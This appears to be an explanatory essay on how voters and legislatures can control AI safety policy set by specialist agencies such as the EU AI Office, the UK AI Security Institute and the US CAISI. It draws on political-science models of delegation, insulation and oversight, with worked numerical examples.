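# Democratic control of AI safety policy made by specialist agencies

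## Who makes AI safety policy, and what public control of it would mean

AI safety policy is the set of public rules and decisions meant to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), such as duties to test models, definitions of what counts as dangerous, and requirements to report incidents. Legislatures write some of these rules, and specialist bodies make much of the rest. These bodies are public agencies, institutes and offices with unelected technical staff. The rules apply mainly to frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable models. Voters in a democracy should be in charge of these decisions, but they rarely see them and might struggle to judge them. This is an old problem of democratic government, and it is acute here because few voters follow the subject closely.

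One such decision is how much computation can go into training an AI model before its developer must test it for dangerous abilities. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets a threshold of 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros). A general-purpose model above it is presumed to pose a systemic risk, and its developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can change the threshold. If the Commission raised it tenfold, a company whose model took 5 × 10^25 operations would no longer have to test it on that ground, and hardly anyone outside the industry would notice. Whether the change was sensible would depend on how well computation predicts danger and how quickly developers learn to get the same ability from less computation.

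In the United States the corresponding threshold, which defines a "covered frontier model", is classified, so voters can't look it up as Europeans can. It is part of a voluntary scheme for testing models' hacking abilities, which President Trump set up in Executive Order 14409 of June 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported in early August that the White House had finalised the scheme. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), points out that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Officials then ask participating developers for up to 30 days' access before anyone else gets the model. Secrecy has a plausible rationale, since a public list of hacking tests would let developers train their models to pass them. The Federation's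 narrower complaint is that with one official in both roles, no outside expert is in a position to catch a mistake.

### The chain from voter to evaluator

A chain of delegation separates voters from that number. Delegation is an elected body's grant of authority to someone else to decide within limits. Voters elect a legislature and, in some countries, a president. The legislature passes a law, or leaves the matter to ministers or the president. They hand the technical work to a specialist body. That body may rely on outside evaluators, which are firms and nonprofits that run evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do). At the end of the chain is the developer, which has the model.

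Political scientists treat each link as a relation between a principal, who grants authority, and an agent, who uses it. The two may want different things, and the agent usually knows more. Hidden information is what the agent knows and the principal does not. For example, an office's staff may know that a new threshold would exempt all but two models, while the minister who signs it does not. Hidden action is conduct the principal cannot observe, such as an evaluator running half the planned tests and reporting the result with full confidence. Disclosure duties and rival experts help against hidden information. Hidden action calls for inspection, or for rewards that depend on results. But results are a poor guide in this field, because one would expect a year without a catastrophe under a good threshold, and quite possibly under a bad one too.

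### Three specialist bodies and their powers

The UK, the US and the EU each have a specialist body at the centre of AI safety policy, but only the EU's can compel developers to do anything.

The UK government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 by ministerial decision, without an act of Parliament, and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. AISI tests frontier models, often before release. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), which compares six oversight arrangements, explains that AISI cannot force a developer to disclose anything, demand changes to a model or block a release. Developers give AISI access voluntarily and can withdraw it.

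Its American counterpart has had three names. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and began as the US AI Safety Institute, which NIST (2024) traced to President Biden's 2023 executive order. In 2025 the Commerce Secretary renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Since autumn 2026 its official name has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the president prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Congress has never formally authorised it, as FedScoop noted in *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its tasks, which include making voluntary agreements with developers, running unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks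 and chemical weapons, assessing foreign models, and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. An office that both tests and promotes an industry is harder to judge than one with a single job, because officials can describe a failure at either task as a success at the other.

The center's access to models also depends on the developers' consent. In May 2026 it announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*). Nobody at the developers or elsewhere in the federal government has a legal duty to heed its findings, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, by Transformer, a publication whose main funder is the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Transformer also reports that the administration used export controls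 to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and that CAISI had only a marginal role in the decision. The federal government therefore does have power to compel developers, but that power belongs to the Commerce Department and the people around the president rather than to the technical experts.

Two bills would change this. One, which the House science committee unanimously approved in June 2026, would write CAISI into law with $20 million a year, as FedScoop reported in *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The other, dated 10 November, would require developers to submit covered models to the NSA, an intelligence agency, for review before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The review would take 30 days, with a possible 30 more, and developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations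 before deploying.

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, which created it by its own decision in January 2024. Its authority over general-purpose models comes from the AI Act, which the European Parliament and the member governments passed. Under the Act, the Commission, acting through the Office, can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these powers.

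### What each link can hide

Legislators can conceal their own responsibility for AI safety policy. They can vote for a law that promises rigorous testing but leaves an agency to set the threshold, then take credit for the promise and blame the agency for the threshold. The EU delegates some of these decisions further, to two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, which translate the AI Act's general requirements, such as human oversight, into technical specifications. Rost objects that this process lacks the democratic authorisation that the Act itself had.

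The executive can often escape legislative oversight simply by not disclosing information. Rost notes that when a developer refuses to give AISI access to a model before release, no rule obliges anyone to tell Parliament or the public, so a member of Parliament who hears of no refusals can't tell whether there were any. In June 2026, according to Transformer, the US administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, and by August members of Congress were asking why.

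Experts can overstate what their tests establish, and ministers can set aside the experts' findings without telling anyone. It also helps to know whom the experts answer to. In October 2026 CNA, in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. According to the report, they would answer to two presidential advisers whom the Commerce Secretary had invited to co-manage the center. A month later, two former officials told the Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some observers think this will bring the center more money and attention, and others fear that it will mute findings the industry dislikes. Either way, when an office answers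 to two superiors, outsiders can't tell whose instructions led to a given decision.

The developer, at the bottom of the chain, has the advantage. The Associated Press points out that companies can limit outside evaluators' access or choose not to use them at all. Even with a company's full cooperation, a test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Any information the evaluators miss is also unavailable to every principal further up the chain.

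### Monitoring and steering

Public control consists of monitoring, which means knowing what officials decided and why, and steering, which means being able to change what they decided. A country can have one without the other. Rost borrows a related test from the political scientist Mark Bovens, who sets three conditions for accountability: others can observe the agent's conduct (information), a competent body can make the agent justify it (debate), and that body can impose consequences (judgment). Information and debate are part of monitoring. Judgment gives only partial steering, because a parliament can have the head of an office dismissed and leave the threshold unchanged.

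AISI publishes evaluation reports and releases its testing software for anyone to use, so an interested citizen can learn a good deal about frontier models from it. Rost rates its accountability "adequate" but rates the British arrangement "failing" on the power to correct or halt the AI systems themselves. He rates the EU AI Act "strained" on accountability and "adequate" on correction. These are one author's judgments, and he asks other analysts to check them. They also cover only control over developers, the last link in the chain. But it seems right that accountability and the power to correct can diverge, so an institute's openness doesn't show that anyone can act on what it finds.

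Steering without monitoring is possible too, since voters can throw out a government whose AI policy they know nothing about. The threat is real but very imprecise, and the next government may keep the same threshold. Control also differs from congruence, which is the agreement between a policy and what a majority says it wants. An office that answers to nobody may happen to choose what most people would have chosen, but the public has no remedy if its views and the office's diverge.

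A legislature exercises control before a decision when it fixes a number in law, limits the range within which officials may move it, sets a budget or confirms an appointment. Control after a decision works through hearings, audits, court cases, repeal and elections. The European threshold is subject to both kinds. Legislators wrote the original number into the Act, and if the Commission changes it, either the Parliament or the Council of member governments can block the change, normally within three months. British and American legislators have much less control beforehand because they did not write the mandates, which ministers can rewrite quickly. Rost counts two shifts in AISI's mandate in its first 15 months, during which bias and discrimination dropped out of its scope. That speed is useful in a fast-moving field, but it gives the flexibility to the executive. Control after a decision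 suits mistakes that can be reversed, and the harms that AI safety policy exists to prevent may not be reversible.

### Salience

How useful these powers are depends partly on whether politicians expect voters to care. Salience is the weight the public gives an issue relative to others. Pollsters commonly measure it by asking people to name the most important issue facing the country, or to rate how important an issue is to their vote.

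The two methods can give very different pictures of the same electorate. A voter who cares about six issues can give only one answer to the first question but can say "major factor" six times to the second. An issue can therefore score low on the first question even though voters are concerned about it, or high on the second even though it decides hardly any votes. Broad wording can also combine different concerns. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, cites a November 2026 exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their choice for Congress. That 56% would include both people angry about their electricity bills and people afraid of losing control of AI systems, and neither group need have heard of a testing threshold. Voters can care about a subject while knowing little about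 the rules that govern it, and this is probably the normal case for AI safety policy.

The dispute is about who should monitor technical rules such as computation thresholds on the public's behalf, and how to hold those people accountable, since nobody seriously expects most voters to do the monitoring themselves. Defenders of insulated expertise want elected politicians to set the goals and leave the details to specialists, because they think short-term pressure would lead specialists to make worse decisions. Others answer that elected bodies can control experts through budgets, procedures and complaints from those affected, without following every technical choice. A third group, which draws on the political scientist Pepper Culpepper's idea of "quiet politics", expects low public attention to give organised interests control of the rules, above all the companies being regulated. Advocates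 of direct decision would give citizens the final say or a formal voice, through ballot measures or assemblies drawn by lot.

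## The case for leaving AI safety rules to insulated experts

An insulated official can make an unpopular decision without risking her job or her agency's budget. Advocates of insulation argue that public attention draws regulators to the wrong risks, and that a politician facing an election will give up a sound rule once supporting it would lose votes.

### Public attention and the choice of risks

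Stephen Breyer, later a US Supreme Court justice, made the classic version of the argument about attention in lectures in 1992, published the next year as *Breaking the Vicious Circle*. He thought American regulators spent enormous sums on small risks while neglecting larger ones. Zubler (1994), in a review also titled *Breaking the Vicious Circle*, recounts Breyer's example of a toxic waste dump in New Hampshire. The site was a swamp where no children ate dirt, and it was already clean enough for a child to do so on 70 days a year without harm. A further $9.3 million of cleaning raised the figure to 245 days.

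Breyer called this tunnel vision. He also complained that publicity largely determines which risks regulators take up. In a 1990 study by the Environmental Protection Agency's science advisers, the public worried about industrial pollution of waterways and hardly at all about radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into homes. The agency's experts ranked radon as the greater risk. The resulting rules were inconsistent. One on aircraft cabin fires cost about $100,000 per life saved, while one on hazardous waste cost $4.2 billion.

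The vicious circle in Breyer's title begins when people overestimate a risk. Congress responds with a strict and badly designed law, the law disappoints, and a more cynical public demands a stricter one. Breyer wanted to break the circle with a small, prestigious group of career civil servants who would compare risks across agencies and set priorities.

The worry also applies to AI. A scandal about fake videos could pull an office's staff away from testing whether models help people make biological weapons. But specialised regulators are prone to tunnel vision, and an agency whose only mission was AI safety would be too. Breyer's remedy is therefore better suited to a body that weighs AI against pandemics and reactor accidents than to an AI agency. It also relies on fairly good estimates of how many people each hazard kills, which nobody has for AI catastrophes.

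At Breyer's confirmation hearings in 1994, Senator Joseph Biden called him "presumptuous and elitist". Breyer argued that a central group would replace many scattered decisions with a few policy choices and publish the criteria behind them, so that Congress and the public could follow what the executive was doing. That defence would not cover the American testing threshold, because it is classified. Zubler accepts most of Breyer's economics but thinks he underrates ordinary people, and cites evidence that workers judge the hazards of their own jobs fairly accurately.

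The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave the argument a psychological basis in *Laws of Fear* (2005). According to Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005), in *Fear of Democracy*, he catalogues mental and social mechanisms that inflate people's fears and would counter them by giving authority to politically insulated experts. In *Misfearing* (2006), Sunstein stresses that people also neglect some serious risks, and he traces both mistakes to bounded rationality, the limits on how well people process information. If he is right, insulation could protect AI safety policy from public indifference as well as panic.

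Kahan and his co-authors reply that people who disagree about a risk often disagree about what a good society looks like. Braman, Kahan and their colleagues argue that expert cost-benefit analysis cuts the law off from those popular ideals. *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* (Kahan and Slovic, 2006) adds that cultural worldviews shape experts' judgments too. Sunstein answers that the cultural differences are largely a product of bounded rationality. His critics concede that insulation might keep risk regulation from becoming a fight over whose way of life the law endorses.

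Their objection has more force against an AI agency's value judgments than against its factual findings, such as whether a model can write working malware. The agency's decision about how long to delay a useful model to make an attack less likely is partly a value judgment, and an expert's training gives her no special authority to make it.

### Promises that politicians may not keep

A government can easily announce that it will block any model that fails a safety test, but the promise is harder to keep when the model belongs to a leading domestic company. The minister then faces lost investment, an angry developer and perhaps a foreign rival about to release something similar, so a waiver becomes attractive. Developers who expect a waiver have less reason to prepare for the test.

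Governments face what economists call a time-consistency problem when the policy that is best to promise differs from the one they will later want to carry out. The standard example is a government that promises low inflation and then overstimulates the economy before an election. Kenneth Rogoff argued in 1985 that an independent central banker with a strong dislike of inflation would leave the public better off, as Alesina and Tabellini recall in *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007). An insulated AI agency could likewise make a threat to block a model believable.

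Governments' interest in AI safety has been unsteady. Whittlestone's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* points to the series of meetings that began as the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and had become the AI Action Summit by the time it met in Paris in early 2025. There the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had not come to talk about AI safety. A defender of insulation would see this as a loss of resolve. It could also be an ordinary change of policy after a change of government. Voters are entitled to such changes, and an agency bound to the priorities of 2023 would have denied them this one.

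A commitment problem alone can't justify insulation, because nearly every area of government has one. Alesina and Tabellini note that tax and spending policy has a severe one, yet societies leave that policy to elected politicians.

### When an insulated official does better

The commitment argument concerns politicians who know the right rule but fail to stick to it. In *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), Maskin and Tirole model a different problem, in which the official knows more than the voters, who can punish her for acting on that knowledge. They call their insulated official a "judge" but say that most of the analysis applies equally to appointed bureaucrats.

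Suppose a country must choose between light and strict testing of frontier models twice, once before an election and once after it. Voters favour light testing both times, but each time there is a 40% chance that they are wrong. They learn whether the first decision was right only after the election. A politician who badly wants another term chooses light testing before the election even when she knows it is wrong, because voters would take strict testing as a sign that her aims differ from theirs. She therefore has a 40% chance of getting the first decision wrong. She follows her own aims on the second decision because she faces no further election.

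An insulated official follows her own aims in both decisions. She knows which option is right, so she chooses wrongly only if her aims differ from what the public would want if it were fully informed. Insulation gives more right decisions on average as long as the chance of such a difference is below 40%. The table shows the expected number of right decisions out of two.

| Chance that the official shares the public's aims | Voters decide directly | Politician set on re-election | Insulated official |
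|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 55% | 1.2 | 1.15 | 1.1 |

In general, let *p* be the chance that the popular option is right and *π* the chance that the official shares the public's aims. Direct votes yield 2*p* right decisions and insulation yields 2*π*. The politician copies the voters first and acts like an insulated official afterwards, so she yields *p* + *π*, which always falls between the other two totals.

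The result depends on some strong assumptions:

- There are only two options, and the official always knows which is better for the public.
- An official whose aims differ from the public's wants exactly the wrong option.
- Politicians and insulated officials come from the same pool, so insulation doesn't change anyone's aims.
- The politician values another term more than getting her way on the first decision.
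- Voters learn nothing about the first decision before they vote.

The assumption about knowledge is too favourable to AI experts, who disagree about a great deal. Suppose the insulated official misreads the evidence a third of the time. With an 80% chance of sharing the public's aims, she would choose correctly only 60% of the time, no better than the voters. That figure includes the times when a badly motivated official reaches the right answer by mistake. If developers can win officials over with favours or job offers, officials also become less likely to share the public's aims, and insulating them becomes less valuable.

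Elections also look better if the politician cares more about the decision than about her job. She then follows her own aims from the start, and voters can remove her if her choice makes them doubt those aims. If there is an 80% chance that she shares the voters' aims, this yields about 1.63 right decisions, slightly more than insulation does. Maskin and Tirole expect politicians to act this way on momentous questions such as going to war, because they care about their legacy. They conclude that elected officials should take the most important decisions, while appointed officials may be better at technical ones and should have narrower discretion. Part of their reason is that an insulated official is more likely to make the effort to find out which option is right, since a politician who did so might have to choose between ignoring the answer and losing her seat.

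AI safety policy can be both technical and momentous, so this advice doesn't settle who should make it, but it does suggest a division of labour. A legislature would decide whether frontier models need a government licence, and specialists would decide how many attempts a model gets in a hacking test. The training threshold is harder to assign because it is a technical number that also determines which companies the law covers.

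Faster feedback changes the result much more. If voters are likely enough to learn before the election whether the first decision was right, even a politician with bad aims may choose correctly to stay in office. The expected number of right decisions can then reach 1 + *π*, or 1.8 in the example, compared with 1.6 for the insulated official. Maskin and Tirole therefore see value in independent boards that evaluate elected officials' decisions. They suggest insulating the evaluators, because an elected monitor might pander to voters too. An AI institute that tested models and published the results could play a similar role while politicians kept making the decisions. In June 2026 the US administration ordered CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, which works against such an arrangement.

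Maskin and Tirole's insulated official answers to nobody. In Alesina and Tabellini's model, the bureaucrat answers to her professional peers and future employers and wants to look as able as possible to them, while the politician only needs to look able enough to win. Results depend on ability, effort and luck, and observers can't tell how much each contributed. When ability varies widely, as it does in difficult technical work, a good result is stronger evidence of talent, so the bureaucrat tries harder. The politician tries less hard, because whether she wins depends more on talent she can't change.

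If the variances of ability and luck are both 1, the marginal reward for effort is 0.5 for the bureaucrat and about 0.28 for the politician. If the variance of ability triples, the figures become 0.75 and 0.20, which is the model's main argument for giving technical tasks to bureaucrats. If instead the variance of luck rises to 9, the bureaucrat's reward drops to 0.1 and the politician's to about 0.13. The levels depend on how much each values her job, so the direction of the changes matters more than the gap between the two figures. An agency that prevents rare catastrophes is probably in this last situation, since a quiet year is poor evidence of good work. The choice of peers also matters, because many of the people best able to judge an AI official's work, and to hire her afterwards, work for the developers she regulates.

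The working-paper version of Alesina and Tabellini's *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* has a longer list of criteria, some of which support giving AI safety policy to bureaucrats and others to politicians. Bureaucrats do better where small, powerful groups, such as frontier AI developers, have large stakes in the outcome. Politicians do better where the public's preferences may change and flexibility is valuable, which also seems true of AI. However, politicians do not necessarily delegate the tasks they should. In a companion paper, Alesina and Tabellini observe that politicians give monetary policy, which is risky, to central banks and often use them as scapegoats when it goes wrong. A government might likewise make an AI agency independent so that it can blame the agency for failures.

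### Tucker's conditions for legitimate delegation

Paul Tucker, a former central banker, thinks most arguments for insulation fail to justify letting experts make the decisions. In The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, he points out that experts can publish advice and leave elected politicians to decide. He thinks only the need for a credible commitment to a widely shared goal justifies giving experts the decision, and then only under further conditions. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints the seven conditions from his book *Unelected Power* (2018). He would want all seven met, after wide public debate, before a legislature insulated an agency from day-to-day politics. AISI, its American counterpart and the EU AI Office are all part of the executive, so the conditions would apply to a future agency.

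An AI safety agency would meet the condition of a real commitment problem if ministers are as tempted to grant waivers as the argument above supposes. Another condition is that society's preferences be stable and concern a major social cost. A catastrophe would certainly be a major cost, but the summits' change of focus suggests that governments' preferences, at least, aren't stable yet.

Tucker also wants confidence that the agency's instruments work, and a community of outside experts who can judge them. Such experts exist, though they often need developers' permission to examine a model. Confidence in the instruments is harder to justify, because tests can't rule out that a model has a dangerous ability.

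Tucker holds that the agency must not make big choices about distribution or values, or shift political power. This condition would let it run evaluations but not decide whether companies may build systems that outperform people at most work. Alesina and Tabellini offer some evidence that Tucker is too strict. They cite a study by Stuti Khemani of two Indian commissions that share out money among the states. Khemani found that the nonpolitical commission followed its fairness criteria more closely than the one made up of politicians.

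The case for insulated experts also requires that legislative committees be able to oversee both the agency and the law it acts under, and their ability to do so varies by country. Society must also be able to give officials enough prestige that they care about fulfilling their mandate. Prestige could motivate AI officials, but a good reputation in government would have to compete with the pay that developers can offer.

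The remaining condition, that the legislature can specify a goal, is the hardest to meet. Tucker insists that the goal be clear and monitorable, because otherwise nobody would know what the agency had committed to. "Prevent severe harm from AI" is clear enough, but to make it monitorable, a legislature might require the agency to keep the yearly chance of an AI-caused disaster below 1 in 10,000. The chance of a decade without disaster would be 99.9% if the agency exactly met that standard, and still about 90% if the true risk were a hundred times higher. Legislators could therefore learn very little from ten years without disaster about whether the agency was meeting the standard.

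Legislators could monitor procedures instead, such as the share of covered models that the agency tested before release, or how often a second laboratory reproduced its findings. These are worth measuring, but an agency could do well on all of them while testing for the wrong dangers. Tucker also wants an agency with several objectives to put one clearly first. The American center both tests models and defends American technology from foreign regulation, with neither goal ranked above the other. The American Interest's *Unelected Power* (2018), a review of Tucker's book, explains that ranking matters because delegating conflicting goals only moves the conflict somewhere else. Tucker also expects legislators to plan how they will monitor the agency and to object publicly when it fails.

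An advocate of insulation can reply that existing agencies would fail the same test. Tucker says that many, perhaps most, independent regulators have several vague goals of equal rank. Money and Banking favours independence for the US Federal Reserve's work on financial stability, even though it finds that work hard to monitor, partly because the information is confidential and partly because the law sets no measurable goal. So falling short of the test need not rule out an independent AI agency. This doesn't answer Tucker's worry that voters can't remove unelected officials as they can a failing government.

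### Compromise out of the public eye

Some defenders of expertise would leave decisions with elected politicians and try instead to reduce public attention to AI. In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht (2026) argues that once an AI issue becomes highly salient, policy on it depends more on the general political mood than on the merits. Politicians attach AI to causes they already have, such as opposition to large corporations. If unemployment rises, voters will blame AI whether or not it is responsible. The gains from AI are spread thinly across the economy, while job losses are visible. Some of the worst dangers, such as biological misuse, may give little warning that the public could recognize.

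Policy becomes less precise as a result. Leicht thinks that most heavy-handed rules for frontier models would push the use of advanced systems inside the laboratories, where democratic governments have less leverage, or would write passing technical details into law. His example of imprecise policy is a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, which he considers ineffective and badly conceived. He grants that public attention is good at stopping proposals. A loose coalition ranging from Nashville artists to people who fear extinction helped defeat proposals for a moratorium, but it agrees on little about what the rules should be. He also accepts that some policies, such as large-scale redistribution to displaced workers, can't pass without public pressure.

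He recommends technocratic compromise on frontier safety, and he wants companies and safety advocates to use their political spending to keep the subject out of campaigns for a while. He admits that the democratic objection troubles him, but answers that elected representatives have some prerogative to work out a solution during their terms, at least until the next presidential election, after which the public can judge their record.

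That answer is reasonable for decisions whose effects show up in time for voters to judge them. It is weaker for testing rules, because the voters in Maskin and Tirole's model also had a record to judge, but it told them nothing useful before the election. The answer also reverses Tucker's order, in which wide public debate comes before delegation. And the people paying to keep an issue quiet may have an interest in how it is settled. Leicht replies that advocates of regulation are well funded and have allies in Washington, unlike the small charities that fought the tobacco industry. Culpepper's work on quiet politics gives reason to be less confident that an issue will be settled fairly when the public pays little attention.

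Bazelon and Yglesias give a reason to expect quiet bargaining to work. In Slow Boring's *The Rise and Importance of Secret Congress* (2021), they argue that the US Congress passes bipartisan laws because the public isn't watching. Passing a famous bill counts as a victory for the president, so members of the other party risk a primary challenge if they help him. Members can trade concessions on an obscure bill because nobody gains a victory when it passes. They cite a ban on plastic microbeads and tighter money-laundering rules, as well as the political scientist Frances Lee's finding that presidential involvement in an issue tends to drive the parties apart. The House science committee's unanimous vote in June 2026 to write CAISI into law would fit the pattern.

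The causation may run the other way, however, because bills that few people oppose make dull news. Brown Political Review's *The Allure of Hidden Bipartisanship* raises this possibility and points out that the 2021 infrastructure law won a bipartisan Senate majority under heavy coverage. David Leonhardt of the New York Times, whom the Dreier Roundtable quotes, lists bipartisan laws on gun violence and same-sex marriage, both prominent subjects. The $2.2 trillion pandemic relief act of March 2020 is another example, and a second Dreier Roundtable post notes that Congress's approval rating peaked at 36% around the time it was sending cash to most households. Bazelon and Yglesias list quiet bills that passed but don't count those that failed, so their evidence can't show how much obscurity helps. Their evidence also concerns whether bills pass, not whether they are good policy. A badly chosen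 testing threshold could pass quietly too, and the mistake might take longer to find with fewer people watching.

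## The case that elected bodies can control experts at a distance

A legislator who has never studied testing thresholds can still learn that one is badly set if someone who has studied them complains to her. Since the 1980s, American political scientists have developed this observation into a theory of how Congress controls agencies whose work its members mostly don't follow.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

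*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) compared two ways of supervising an agency. In police-patrol oversight, a committee inspects a sample of the agency's decisions on its own initiative. In fire-alarm oversight, the committee gets involved only when somebody complains, and legislators set up rules that let affected people, rival firms or the press find out what the agency is doing and object.

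Many scholars had taken the shortage of patrols as a sign that Congress neglected its job. Wikisum's *McCubbins and Schwartz*, a page of graduate students' notes on the article, lists the explanations that McCubbins and Schwartz rejected: that policy had become too complex for Congress to supervise, that members wanted to keep agencies out of politics, and that power in Congress was too scattered. They thought that members got more from fire alarms, because other people do the watching at their own expense and the member who answers a complaint gets the credit.

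Fire alarms may also catch more violations than inspections do. Suppose an AI agency makes 200 decisions a year and four of them go against what the legislators who passed the law wanted. A committee that inspected 20 decisions at random would miss all four about 65% of the time. A developer whose model the agency had wrongly held back would notice at once and could tell the committee where to look. Complaints also help when a law's goal is vague. An inspector can't easily tell whether a waiver violates a duty to "prevent severe harm", but if a biologist objects that the agency skipped a test of whether the model helps users work with pathogens, legislators have a specific omission to approve or condemn.

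Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the system works, because hearings will be rare if agencies behave well for fear of complaints, but also if nobody is paying attention. In 1983, Weingast and Moran argued that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American consumer protection and competition agency, had followed the preferences of its congressional committees even while the committees seemed passive. Terry Moe disputed their reading of the evidence. There is better evidence that hearings matter when they happen. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, finds that they have a sizeable effect on agencies' behaviour, although he thinks Congress is poorly designed to provide them.

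A complaint helps only if legislators can tell whether to believe it. Lupia and McCubbins (1994) reject the claim that legislators must rubber-stamp experts' decisions, because legislators can draw on many sources of expert advice. *Learning from Oversight* (1994), their companion article, is about when legislators can learn from such sources. A complaint is informative if the person making it shares the legislators' aims or would be penalized for lying. Suppose a developer would gain $2 million by using a false complaint to delay a rival's model, and a committee exposes one false complaint in five. The penalty would have to exceed $10 million to deter the developer from lying.

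### Procedures that favour chosen interests

Legislators can also influence an agency's decisions by setting the procedures it must follow, as McCubbins, Noll and Weingast argued in *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987). American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and explain their final choice. Lawyers tend to defend these duties as a matter of fairness, but McCubbins and his co-authors pointed out that the duties also give politicians early warning. An agency that has to announce its plans can't surprise Congress with a finished policy that already has supporters.

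Procedures can also favour particular groups, which is known as stacking the deck. One way to do this is to assign the burden of proof. Suppose an agency tests 100 models and finds 30 safe, 10 dangerous and 60 unclear. It blocks 10 if it has to prove danger, but 70 if developers have to prove safety. Legislators can make that difference without changing the agency's staff or tests, and without understanding the tests themselves. The choice matters a great deal for AI because the limits of testing may make unclear cases common.

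Administrative procedures don't always help the people whom legislators meant to favour. In *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, Balla (1998) studied a reform of doctors' fees under Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. He found that the agency responded more to doctors who expected lower fees than to the reform's intended beneficiaries. He adds that Congress may still have influenced the agency by other means. His result suggests that a comment period on an AI testing rule might mainly help the companies that stand to lose from the rule.

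Much of American AI safety policy also falls outside these procedures. The duty to publish a proposal and invite comments applies to binding rules, not to the American center's voluntary agreements, which officials and developers can negotiate in private.

### When to delegate

Whether legislators should delegate to experts depends on how much the experts know and how far their aims differ from the legislators'. Suppose strictness runs from 0 (no AI safety rules) to 10 (a ban on frontier models). The legislators want 4 but can't foresee how a rule will work in practice. Developers may learn to get the same abilities from less computation, so that a rule written at 4 has the effect of a 1. Or the required tests may be so slow that the rule has the effect of a 7. These two outcomes are equally likely.

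These models usually measure the loss from a policy as the square of its distance from the ideal, so one large error counts for more than several small ones. If the legislators' ideal is 4, a fixed rule that misses it by 3 in either direction gives them a loss of 9. A regulator who can see how the rule is working would adjust it to the level she prefers. If she prefers 6, the legislators' loss is 4, and they should delegate. If she prefers 8, their loss is 16, and they would do better with the fixed rule.

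More generally, a fixed rule produces an outcome equal to the legislators' ideal plus an error that averages zero. Their expected loss is the expected square of that error, which is its variance, *σ*². A fully informed regulator removes the error but shifts the outcome by her own bias, *b*, so the legislators' loss is *b*². They should therefore delegate when *σ*² is greater than *b*².

Real experts remove only part of the uncertainty. The rest causes the same loss whoever decides, so delegating is better when the variance that the expert removes exceeds the square of her bias. Suppose the regulator's tests remove only a third of the variance of 9. Then even the regulator who prefers 6 isn't worth delegating to, because her tests reduce the expected loss by 3 and her bias adds 4. The case for delegating AI safety policy is therefore weaker if evaluations reveal little about real danger, even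 when the evaluators know more than anyone else.

Legislators can also delegate within limits. *Delegating Powers* (Epstein and O'Halloran, 1999) studies how tightly they set those limits. Suppose the law lets the regulator tighten the rule by at most three points. When the rule has the effect of a 1, both regulators want to tighten it by more than that, so the limit stops them at 4, the level the legislators want. When it has the effect of a 7, they move it to 6 or 8 as before.

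| Legislators' expected loss | Regulator prefers 6 | Regulator prefers 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 9 | 9 |
| Regulator adjusts freely | 4 | 16 |
| Regulator may tighten by up to 3 points | 2 | 8 |

With the limit, delegating even to the regulator who prefers 8 is worthwhile. The example makes limits look somewhat more useful than they would be for AI, because the legislators knew in advance how far off the rule could be, which they would rarely know about AI. Bawn (1995), which Wikisum also summarises, describes a trade-off in which tighter controls make it easier to predict what an agency will do but harder for the agency to find the best regulation.

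Legislators seem to behave roughly as the rule recommends. Epstein and O'Halloran found that Congress gave agencies less discretion in major post-war laws when the other party held the presidency, which is when an agency's aims are most likely to differ from the congressional majority's. Legislators also write more specific laws when they doubt an agency's future loyalty, according to works cited by Hall and Miler (2008), including Huber and Shipan's *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002). Huber and Shipan add that legislators need enough time and staff to write such laws. A legislature with few technical staff may therefore give an AI agency a vague mandate even though it distrusts the agency.

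In *Spatial Models of Delegation* (2004), Bendor and Meirowitz checked which of these results depend on convenient assumptions. Few of them require legislators to dislike risk. If losses grew in proportion to distance instead of its square, legislators would lose 3 under the fixed rule and 2 under the regulator who prefers 6, so they would still delegate. But many of the results depend on assuming that every policy's outcome is equally uncertain, which seems doubtful for AI. Legislators can probably predict the effects of requiring developers to publish test results better than the effects of requiring a licence for every frontier model. They can reduce their uncertainty by choosing the more familiar policy, and then they need the expert less.

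### How far an agency can drift

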